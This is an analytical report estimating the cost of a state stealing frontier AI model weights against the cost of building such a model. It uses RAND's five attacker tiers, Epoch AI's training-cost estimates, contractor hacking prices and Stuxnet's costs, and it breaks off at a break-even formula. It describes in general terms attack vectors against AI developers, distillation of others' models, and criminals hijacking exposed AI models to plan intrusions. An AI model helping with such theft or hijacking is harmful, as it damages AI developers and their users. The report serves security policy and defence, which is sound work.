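# Stealing frontier AI models compared with building them: costs, cyber budgets and state incentives

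## What can be stolen, and what the comparison measures

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models with very large amounts of data, specialised chips and research staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), puts the cost of these resources at hundreds of millions of US dollars for a developer starting from scratch. The finished model is a set of computer files, and anyone who copies them and has suitable hardware can run it. This is the basis for the claim that a state could steal a frontier model for a small fraction of what it would cost to build one.

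It is hard to say how small a fraction of the cost of building a model it takes to steal one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American policy research organisation RAND, sorts attacking operations into five tiers by their resources, and the top tier covers budgets of up to $1 billion. A theft at that ceiling would cost more than building a model for hundreds of millions. A theft from one of the lower tiers might cost almost nothing compared with everything a leading company spends on research. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a statement about "the gap" is not very informative unless it specifies which theft and which building cost it compares.

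### Weights

Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. During training, a computer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights slightly to improve its answers. The model's knowledge of subjects such as French or chemistry comes from this training, not from programmers entering it by hand, and is stored in the weights.

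OpenAI described weights as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files" in a statement quoted by The Decoder, a technology news site. A thief can copy these files and leave the originals in place, so the company may not notice the theft, and it has no way of getting the copy back.

RAND estimated in 2024 that frontier models take up terabytes of storage, and it expected them to grow. A thief could easily store the files, since a terabyte fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Getting them out is harder because a transfer of that size takes time and shows up in network traffic, and RAND says the files' size helps the defender. But a company that sells access to its model has to keep the model online for customers, which limits how far it can isolate the machines that hold the weights.

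RAND chose to study weights ahead of a company's other secrets because producing them takes expensive computing, data and improvements in training methods. A rival who wants equivalent weights without stealing them has to assemble all of these again. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network the weights belong to, and the computing power to run the model. RAND thinks a thief could perhaps infer the architecture from the weights, and would in any case find it easier to steal than the weights themselves.

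### Training, inference and the final run

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of text, images or sound. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. This stage uses less computing and much more human work.

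Everything after that is inference, which means running the trained model to get answers or work from it. Answering a single question takes very little computing, but the total can be large if many people use the model, or if it is a reasoning model, which works through many intermediate steps before it answers.

The final training run is the computation that produces the released model. Some of the best-known figures for what a model cost cover only this run. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that when the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a training cost for its V3 model, it said the figure left out earlier research and experiments.

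A figure for the final run alone usually leaves out the larger part of the spending. Before that run, a developer tries out designs at small scale, generates artificial training data, and trains models that it never releases. The compute for all of this, including the final run, is usually called research and development (R&D) compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, by the research institute Epoch AI, gives final runs a small share at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. The share would be somewhat larger if compute were counted in calculations instead of dollars, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when a job crashes or someone is hunting for a bug, than during a final run, when engineers take care to keep them busy.

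The cost of building a model can mean the final training run, all the computing that led up to it, or the computing plus salaries, data and buildings. These sums are very different, and how much a thief saves by taking the weights depends on which one is used.

### The other two assets

Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* lists customer data, product plans and code among the things an AI company has to protect besides weights. Apart from weights, the assets that give an outsider a shortcut to a capable model are algorithmic insights and model outputs.

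Algorithmic insights are techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish them from weights by how a thief can use them. A thief with a weight file can run the model, adapt it and benefit from it immediately, without further research. An insight is useful only once somebody trains a model with it, which takes chips, data and engineers, but it can be reused in every later model. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and training then favours the kind they prefer. A rival that had learned the core of this technique before researchers published it would have had no model to deploy, but could have improved every language model it later trained.

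Insights also leak in ways that weights do not. Some run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few spoken sentences. They sit in documents, in chat messages and in the heads of people who may change jobs. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with the company's practices, who said that anyone at OpenAI who could access its code could also see the technical details behind many of its projects. The same article recounts the arrest in October 2026 of an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. An audio recorder could capture an idea discussed there, but not terabytes of weights.

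A thief who takes a model's weights gets few of the developer's research insights, according to Banerjee in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal post on an attacker's possible motives. The weights reveal the architecture but little else about how the developer built the model. The one exception he allows is that a thief could question the model about the developer's internal documents if it was trained on them. He also suspects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the research secrets too. That is a fair point, but the thief would have got those secrets from the wider intrusion rather than from the weights.

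Model outputs, the answers a model gives its users, matter to a thief because they can be used for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models, using a large "teacher" to improve a smaller and cheaper "student". An outsider can do it with somebody else's model without any intrusion, given a way to ask it a great many questions. Brundage thinks it is hard to defend against this without making the product less useful. The outsider gets an imitation, however, and Bengio and colleagues add that distillation cannot by itself push the frontier forward, because it needs an existing teacher. That limit may matter little to a state that wants to be less far behind. Just Security, a law and policy journal, treats distillation as part of China's wider effort to narrow the gap with the United States.

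Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights for anyone to download and run on their own hardware. A recent example is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some closed frontier models on certain tasks. Open-weight models make stealing a closed model less valuable, because the thief could have had a fairly good model for free.

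### State intrusion and ordinary cybercrime

Most computer crime is opportunistic, so its prices are a poor guide to what a state would pay. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* describes a typical case from 2026, which the security company Symantec caught with a decoy server. The criminals' tool searched the internet for unprotected AI models, used them to plan further break-ins at their owners' expense, and installed software that mines cryptocurrency. The criminals did not care whose model they used and would have moved on from any that was protected. They had no use for the weights themselves. A state that wants a particular frontier model cannot switch targets so easily, because only one or a few companies have it. But it can wait, try again after a failure, and combine hacking with recruited insiders, all without needing to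 make a profit. At a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants treated the theft of weights as a strategic and geopolitical risk as well as a corporate one, and worried that security at many AI companies was still closer to that of a university or a start-up.

### Four questions

Suppose a company spends $100 million designing a jet engine, and a rival steals the complete drawings for $1 million, or one per cent of that cost. If the rival already makes engines, the drawings might save it $60 million of design work, but it would still have to spend the other $40 million repeating tests. If it has no foundry that can cast turbine blades, the drawings save it nothing, because it cannot build the engine even with them. The theft costs the same in both cases. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the drawings cost $10 million on average, which a rival that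 already makes engines would still gladly pay.

The comparison between stealing and building AI models also involves four separate questions, and a low figure for one does not answer the others.

1. What does the theft cost? This depends on how well the company guards the weights, and also on what one counts. An agency that already employs its hackers pays comparatively little for one more operation. A government that starts with nothing has to pay for the whole apparatus.

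2. How likely is it to succeed? The agency pays for its failures as well, and it may not get many tries. Banerjee raises the possibility that a thief has only "one chance", because the companies would tighten their security after a theft, though he adds that he would not be surprised if there were many. The public record is of little help, since nobody has publicly confirmed a state's theft of a frontier model's weights, and a state that had managed it would have good reason to keep quiet.

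3. What spending does it replace? For a state that wants one good model and no more, arguably the whole effort that led to that model. A state that wants to go on producing models saves far less, because the next one needs experiments and a final run of its own. There is some indirect evidence for this in the behaviour of companies that follow the leaders and can learn from them legally. In practice, Epoch AI observes, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (another name for Z.ai) still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so whatever they pick up from others has not removed the need to experiment. That evidence concerns borrowed ideas and not stolen weights, but a weight file contains even less about how to run the next experiment. One also has to subtract what the state could have had for free. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, Banerjee argues, stolen frontier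 weights add little.

4. What must the thief still supply? Chips and electricity for inference, at the least, and engineers who can get an unfamiliar model working. RAND regarded the computing for inference as a modest requirement in 2024, and for a small team using the model for a narrow purpose it probably still is. Reasoning models have since raised the amount of computing that each answer takes, and a state that wanted to use a stolen model across its economy or its armed forces would need data centres on a matching scale. It would need the same data centres for a model that it had built itself, so this expense does not reduce what the theft saves. It does mean that a state without them gets much less out of the theft, however little it paid for the file.

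## What it costs to build a frontier model

A final training run consists of an enormous number of additions and multiplications, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Chip makers publish how many of these a chip can do per second at full speed. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and the fraction of full speed that they reach on average is their utilisation. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so the price that matters is the rent of one chip for one hour. Epoch AI puts these together in a formula:

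> cost of the run = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

The part in brackets is the number of operations one chip performs in an hour (3,600 seconds). Dividing the run's total operations by this gives the chip-hours it needs.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $225 million on Nvidia's H800 chips, assuming 25 per cent utilisation and a price of $2 per chip-hour. That is two to ten times as many operations as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. At full speed, an H800 performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so at 25 per cent utilisation it completes about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ an hour. The run would therefore need about 112 million chip-hours, or about three months with 50,000 chips.

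The chip's speed is published, but outsiders have to guess the rest. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for most of the training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The example costs $120 million at 35 per cent utilisation and $1.50 an hour, and $560 million at 15 per cent and $3.00.

Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training favours the successful ones, widens the range further. The chips spend most of this stage generating the attempts, which uses them inefficiently. Epoch AI's study gives a utilisation for this stage of 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. If a tenth of the operations in the example were reinforcement learning at 5 per cent utilisation, that tenth would cost about $112 million instead of $22 million, and the whole run would cost about $315 million.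 The number of operations is therefore a less reliable guide to cost for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

### Estimates for real runs

For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI had better evidence about the computers than about the number of operations. It therefore skipped the first part of the formula and multiplied chips by hours by price. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, again at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges (65,000 chips, 120 days and $2) give a cost of about $375 million.

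More recently, Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million. This assumes 246 million H100-hours at $1.90 to $2.20 each. Epoch AI's second method, which added up the cost of electricity and of wear on purchased chips, also gave $490 million. The agreement does little to confirm the figure, because both methods start from the same estimate of how much computing xAI used, which rests largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague". Electricity is a small part of the second estimate. At Epoch AI's prices, the 310 gigawatt-hours that it estimates for Grok 4 would cost between $25 million and $62 million.

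Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database, with data up to July 2026, to chart the record cost of a single training run over time. The record is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times what it was when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) cites a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run in 2024. Epoch AI extrapolated the trend and expected the largest runs to pass a billion dollars by 2027. Public estimates don't support Amodei's forecast, but companies rarely disclose these costs, so the database could easily be missing a more expensive run.

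### The research behind the run

The record has risen slowly partly because developers have spent their money on things other than final training runs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computing for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5. Its yearly spending on R&D compute, however, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 likely took more computing than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, so comparing only their final runs would probably put the two models in the wrong order.

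The $5 billion for 2024 is the most useful single figure for a leader's costs, but it is less certain than it sounds. It comes from documents that OpenAI prepared for investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. Press reports gave $3 billion for training compute, plus $1 billion for research compute that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI took this to mean two years and doubled the $1 billion. If it had assumed three years, the total would be $6 billion.

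About $480 million of the $5 billion (9.6 per cent) went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released between spring 2024 and spring 2025. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that $480 million. The rest of the $5 billion paid for experiments and other research.

In March 2026 Epoch AI checked whether other companies spend the same way. MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong that January. MiniMax spent about $141 million from October 2024 to September 2025, and Z.ai about $216 million from July 2024 to June 2025. Neither company published the cost of its final runs, so Epoch AI estimated those costs with the formula. It assumed that a company pays for a model about three months before releasing it, so it matched each year of spending with the models released one quarter later. Because the inputs were uncertain, it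 repeated the calculation 50,000 times, each time drawing utilisation, price and any undisclosed operation counts at random from plausible ranges.

MiniMax spent about $32 million on final training runs, or 22.6 per cent of its R&D compute spending, and Z.ai spent about $27 million, or 12.3 per cent. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. Epoch AI notes that this estimate is too low because it removes Hailuo's final runs from the numerator but leaves Hailuo's research spending in the denominator.

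A company's annual spending also covers more than one model. OpenAI's $5 billion supported GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, several reasoning models and a video generator, and many of the experiments presumably helped more than one of them. GPT-4.5 therefore cost less than $5 billion but more than the roughly $375 million spent on its final training run. Nobody outside OpenAI can divide the shared spending between models, and OpenAI may not be able to either.

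### Staff, data and failed runs

Computing is the largest expense of an AI developer but not the only one. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three companies, in millions of dollars:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with "other") | 48 | 72 |
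| Other | | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The two Chinese columns come from the companies' own documents, but MiniMax's R&D compute for nine months in this table is at least as large as the twelve-month figure in the March study. The table and the study must therefore use different accounting, and small differences between them mean little. The Anthropic column comes from press reports of the company's projections in December 2025, and Epoch AI calls it "somewhat speculative".

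Anthropic has since filed to sell its shares to the public, which allows a rough check. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, from the same period a year before. That implies about $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Spending was growing, so a full-year total near the $6.8 billion in Epoch AI's table (R&D and inference together) is quite plausible.

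Anthropic spent $7 billion in 2025 excluding inference for customers, which is a cost of selling a model rather than building it. That figure still includes things like marketing, so development cost between $4.1 billion and $7 billion. OpenAI reportedly spent $34 billion in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, traces that figure to accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified. It covers the whole business, including serving a very large number of users, so it is a poor measure of what a model costs to develop.

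Staff accounted for 15 per cent of all spending at MiniMax and 23 per cent at Z.ai. For models of the GPT-4 era, Epoch AI estimated that research staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of development cost, hardware 47 to 67 per cent and energy 2 to 6 per cent. The MiniMax and Z.ai totals include customer service and marketing, which Epoch AI's older figures leave out, so the lower shares don't show that staff have become cheaper. Epoch AI's figures suggest that a builder who budgets only for hardware may be short by a third or more.

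These accounts don't list data separately. R&D compute already includes the computing used to produce synthetic data. Text licences and payments to people who write or rate answers presumably fall under "other". At MiniMax that category, which also includes rent and advertising, came to $86 million, so the company spent at most that much on licences and these payments unless it booked them elsewhere.

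The R&D figure already includes the computing used for runs that crash and models that the developer abandons, so adding failed runs separately would count them twice. Only estimates that start with the final run leave them out. A newcomer would probably waste more than an experienced company, and might also complete a run but get a disappointing model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* observes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements. If they are right, xAI paid for the computing of a leading model, at a cost Epoch AI estimates at $490 million, without getting all of the quality.

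### How fast the bill is growing

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, it spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate of almost $40 billion. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's compute spending quadruples every year and OpenAI's triples. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). It has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

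These totals cover all computing, including the chips used to answer customers' questions, so they are not building costs, and the $10 billion would be an especially misleading price for a model. Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides them, but it reports the cost of serving paying customers in its filing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses that figure to calculate the rest. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, of which $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at most $640 million to free users. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier.

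So the part that includes development grew about fivefold in a year, somewhat faster than the total. This part is slightly too broad a measure of development, because it also includes any use of Claude, Anthropic's model, by employees who do no research.

Applying the same proportions to the third quarter gives about $6.5 billion for research and internal use, but that is probably too high. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that $5 billion of the quarter's spending went on short-term capacity, which cost significantly more than capacity under long contracts. Anthropic said customers wanted more computing than it had, so much of the extra capacity may well have gone to them.

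Much of the future spending is already under contract. By autumn 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase and lease agreements worth about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September. Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) notes that it must make many of the payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Because spending is growing so fast, any ratio between the cost of theft and the cost of building goes out of date within a year, so a 2024 building cost is a poor comparison for a 2026 theft.

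### What the thief would otherwise have spent

Stealing a model saves the thief whatever it would otherwise have spent on one that served the same purpose. The developer's spending is only a rough guide to that amount. Suppose a state steals a model that cost $5 billion to develop. If the state's own companies could have built an equally useful one for $800 million, the theft saved at most $800 million. A state that would never have tried to build a model saves no money by stealing one. The model may still be worth a lot to it, but the developer's spending doesn't show how much.

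The owner's bill usually overstates what a follower, meaning a state or company behind the frontier, would have to spend, because it includes the cost of discovery. A leading company doesn't know in advance which ideas will work at scale, and has to pay for the ones that don't. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted by Transformer, says that a developer wants to be sure it has "algorithmically got the right thing" before it commits to a large training run. A follower can avoid some of this spending by reading publications, picking up rumours, studying how a leading model behaves or training on its outputs, and sometimes it helps just to know that something is possible.

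A follower that already knew every recipe would pay only for the final training runs. On OpenAI's figures for 2024, that would mean $480 million instead of $5 billion. No real follower knows every recipe, so the actual saving depends on how much it already knows.

Epoch AI compared three companies to see whether followers can skip experiments. If they can, final training runs should take a larger share of their R&D compute than of OpenAI's. MiniMax's 22.6 per cent fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3 per cent is hardly different from OpenAI's 9.6 per cent. Because the data cover only three companies, with wide error bars on each, Epoch AI concludes that the evidence is not strong either way.

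Even a clear result would not have shown how much cheaper it is to follow than to lead. MiniMax could have spent a high share on final runs because it learned from others, because it trained one expensive video model, or because it had little money left for research. Measuring the savings would require comparing what a leader and a follower each spent to reach the same level of capability. Comparing total budgets isn't enough, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 was about 35 times MiniMax's and 23 times Z.ai's, but part of that difference bought better models.

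Followers also save money by paying for compute later. The price of renting an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024, according to Epoch AI. That drop alone would cut the cost of an identical run by about a quarter. Waiting doesn't save money every year, as Anthropic's expensive short-term capacity in 2026 shows.

All of these figures assume that the builder can rent chips at market prices. A state may have to buy them instead if it wants to keep its project secret or if foreign cloud companies won't serve it. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. The 50,000 chips in the opening example would draw around 73 megawatts with their surrounding equipment, so at the same rate they would cost nearly $3 billion, more than ten times the rent for the run. The state could use the chips for later models too, so only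 part of that cost should count towards the first. Stealing a model wouldn't save the full amount either, because the state would still need chips to run it.

What the leader spends to build a frontier model of late 2026 is fairly clear. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent money on training, research and internal use at a rate of about $12 billion a year, excluding most salaries. If final training runs still take about a tenth of that, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, even a follower who already knew everything would pay more than $1 billion for computing to match a year of Anthropic's releases, and less to match only one. A real follower would pay something between that and Anthropic's full spending. A thief who could build the model as a follower instead would save at most that amount by stealing it.

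## What it costs to steal one

Nobody has published what it costs to steal a frontier model's weights, so an estimate has to start from potential attackers and their resources. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) covers both in detail and draws on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and most of the others were government or industry specialists in information security.

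They used these interviews and published reports to compile a list of 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. The list ranges from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets, though not necessarily to steal AI models.

### Five tiers of attacker

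The study sorts attacking operations into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5:

| Tier | Typical example | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attackers already have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Opportunistic professionals | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
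| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the best cyber agencies | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

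The OC3 row describes a hacking group, but the tier also includes insiders, such as a senior researcher who decides to copy the weights. An insider has far less money and hacking skill than the group but already has access to sensitive systems. Nevo and colleagues put the two together because defending against either takes a similar investment. The $1 million ceiling therefore doesn't indicate how much a state would have to pay an insider.

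An OC4 operation employs hackers alongside people who recruit informants or get into buildings. It also has state powers, including legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. According to Nevo and colleagues, the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 such operations a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations that are those countries' highest priorities.

The budgets define kinds of attacker, not the measured price of stealing weights. A state might manage the theft for $2 million or spend $10 million and fail. Each budget is also a ceiling, so a theft can cost much less than the budget of the tier it falls in. A $60 million theft is too expensive for OC4 and so belongs in OC5, although it uses only six per cent of that tier's budget.

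### What a bigger budget buys

The experts also estimated how likely each tier of operation was to succeed with each attack vector. They used a scale from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent) and assumed that the target was an average technology company with ordinary security.

An OC4 operation scores 5 on nine of the 38 methods. One of the nine is finding and using an individual zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor does not know about or has not yet fixed. A single weakness is often enough to compromise a company, so an OC4 budget would probably be enough for an ordinary target.

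OC5 scores higher than OC4 on 24 of the methods and the same on the other 14. The differences are largest for methods needed against a well-guarded target. The chance of getting into a network with no outside connection rises from 20–40 per cent to 60–80 per cent, and the chance of getting an agent hired by the company rises from 40–60 per cent to more than 80 per cent.

A success here means one useful step towards the weights, and a complete theft may take several. If it takes five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. With a 60 per cent chance at each step, it is about 8 per cent. These figures only show how quickly the odds fall as the number of steps grows, because real steps are not independent and an attacker who fails at one can often try another route.

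The scores summarise expert opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and Nevo and colleagues used a rough centre of the views they heard instead of calculating an average. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Their answers varied most for physical access, spying, attacks through suppliers and unusual ways of reaching data or networks. The largest differences between OC4 and OC5 are all in these areas, so the estimates are least reliable for the most expensive thefts.

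Nevo and colleagues warn that the scores may be too low. Many of the national security experts told them that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Marginal and full cost

The marginal cost of an operation is what one more operation costs an agency that already has its staff, tools and access. The full cost adds a share of what it took to build all of that:

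> full cost = marginal cost + cost of the agency's capability ÷ number of operations that use it

Suppose an agency spends $500 million a year on staff and tools and carries out 100 operations. Each operation's share is $5 million. If one operation needs another $2 million for rented servers and payments to informants, its marginal cost is $2 million and its full cost is $7 million. If a government set up the same agency for a single theft, the full cost would be $502 million.

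Nevo and colleagues point out that the common practice of judging security by what an attack would cost can mislead when the attacker is a state, because states routinely develop and maintain capabilities that they can use many times. For example, it might cost $500,000 (their illustration, not a market price) to buy or develop a Chrome browser exploit that lets an attacker run code on the victim's computer, but a state that already has one can attack again for much less.

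The OC4 budget looks more like a marginal cost than a full one. Split among 100 people working for a year, $10 million is $100,000 each, with nothing left for servers, software flaws or bribes. That would probably not cover an experienced specialist's salary and overheads in a rich country. The definition also lists infrastructure separately, as something the attackers already have.

OC3 and OC5 both allow more money per person-year than OC4. OC3 allows $200,000 if "several months" means six, and OC5 allows about $333,000 if "years" means three. At $300,000 per person-year, the people in an OC4 operation would cost $30 million, three times the tier's ceiling.

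Labour can also be much cheaper than this. In February 2024 somebody leaked the internal files of i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for government customers. The Day's *Leaked files from Chinese firm show vast international hacking effort* (2024) cites Adam Kozy, a former FBI analyst, who said that many hackers work for less than $1,000 a month, which he considered surprisingly low even for China. A hundred people at that wage would cost at most $1.2 million a year and leave $8.8 million of an OC4 budget for everything else. But a state probably couldn't hire the experienced and varied staff of an OC4 operation so cheaply.

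### What software flaws cost

An attacker who had to buy every flaw, at $500,000 each, would pay $5 million for ten. That is half of an OC4 budget, but only 0.1% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024.

A state may not have to buy software flaws. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nevo describes a Chinese regulation that requires any researcher or organisation with a presence in China to report the flaws they find to the government. He says the government then passes them to its offensive cyber organisations. He adds that a capable attacker can break into the channels people use to report flaws to software companies, and so receive a continuous supply of new ones.

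Market prices for zero-days are a better guide to a newcomer's costs than to an established agency's. But the agency still risks losing access to other targets when it uses a zero-day on an AI company, because the company may discover the flaw and the vendor may then fix it for everyone.

### What contractors charge

The evidence on what governments pay for complete intrusions is better. In March 2025 American prosecutors published charges against eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, i-Soon charged Chinese security agencies between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it successfully hacked. At those prices, an OC4 budget would pay for between about 133 and 1,000 inboxes.

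The leaked files contain similar prices. Star Tribune reports that one Chinese local authority paid under $15,000 for access to a private website of Vietnam's traffic police. The most expensive item it mentions is a collection of personal information behind social media accounts, for $278,000. The Record reports that data from Vietnam's economy ministry appears to have sold for $55,000. An analyst it quotes called this "pretty damn cheap" and said the price showed how poorly the ministry had protected itself.

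Contractors' prices are in one respect more informative than an agency's own marginal cost, because a contractor has to recover its wages, tools and overheads from its customers. If it charges only for the inboxes it gets into, those fees also have to cover its failed attempts. Its prices should therefore be fairly close to the full cost of this kind of work, unless it sells at a loss.

However, i-Soon's work was very different from stealing a frontier model. It often got in by sending emails that tricked people into giving up their passwords, and this did not always work. According to the indictment, its employees sent such emails to more than 100 accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 2017 and got nothing. In 2018 a former employee tried about 63 accounts at the Department of Commerce and its trade agency. He also failed, partly because the trade agency required proof of identity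 besides the password.

Some of the stolen data was also cheap because nobody had ordered it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* (2025), i-Soon sometimes broke into systems on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer among at least 43 bureaus of the security agencies. A state that wants a particular company's weights can't settle for whatever is easy to steal. All of these claims about i-Soon's business are allegations that no court has tested.

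i-Soon as a whole may be a better comparison than its price list. At times it had more than 100 employees, about as many as an OC4 operation, and in 2021 it took in tens of millions of dollars. Hiring the whole company for a year might have cost several times the OC4 ceiling. The comparison is loose because part of i-Soon's revenue came from selling software and training, but it is another sign that $10 million is low for the full cost of a hundred people's work.

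### What Stuxnet cost

Stuxnet cost far more than anything i-Soon sold. The United States and Israel designed this malicious software, which attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant in 2010. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, analysed its costs and benefits to test the common belief that hacking favours the attacker. She found that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the Iranian defenders probably only tens of millions. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), she calls these order-of-magnitude estimates, made largely to show how uncertain such estimates are.

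At hundreds of millions of dollars, Stuxnet would fall in OC5, but much of the money went on things a thief of weights doesn't need. Slayton writes in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, an International Security policy brief on the same research, that intelligence was the great expense. The attackers had to learn how Iran ran its centrifuges, and engineers generally keep such knowledge in their heads rather than on computers.

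Stuxnet's developers also wanted the damage to look like ordinary equipment failure. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes an estimate that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. This included building a working copy of part of the plant and running it with real uranium hexafluoride, the gas that the centrifuges enrich. Someone stealing model weights has to avoid detection while copying the files but doesn't need a replica of the victim's data centre.

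Slayton describes breaking into information systems as easy and relatively cheap compared with causing physical damage, which suggests that stealing weights should cost less than Stuxnet did. But her examples are identity theft and the hacking of the Democratic National Committee, and an AI company that expected a state to attack it might be much better defended than the committee was.

In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, Valeriano (2017) reviews Slayton's article and objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. Slayton replied that she chose it because it was influential rather than typical. Stuxnet would be useless as an estimate of the average cost of a state operation, but it does show that states have been willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single operation, so the OC5 budget is not purely hypothetical.

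Even a well-documented successful intrusion tends to look cheaper than it was. Slayton points out that intruders rarely reveal the failed efforts that came before it, which are part of the cost. This secrecy leads outsiders to underestimate both what states can do and how much they spend on failures.

### Break-even probabilities

An attempted theft saves money on average if the chance of success multiplied by the spending it would replace is greater than the cost of the attempt. The lowest chance at which this works is the break-even probability:

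> break-even probability = cost of the attempt ÷ spending that a successful theft replaces

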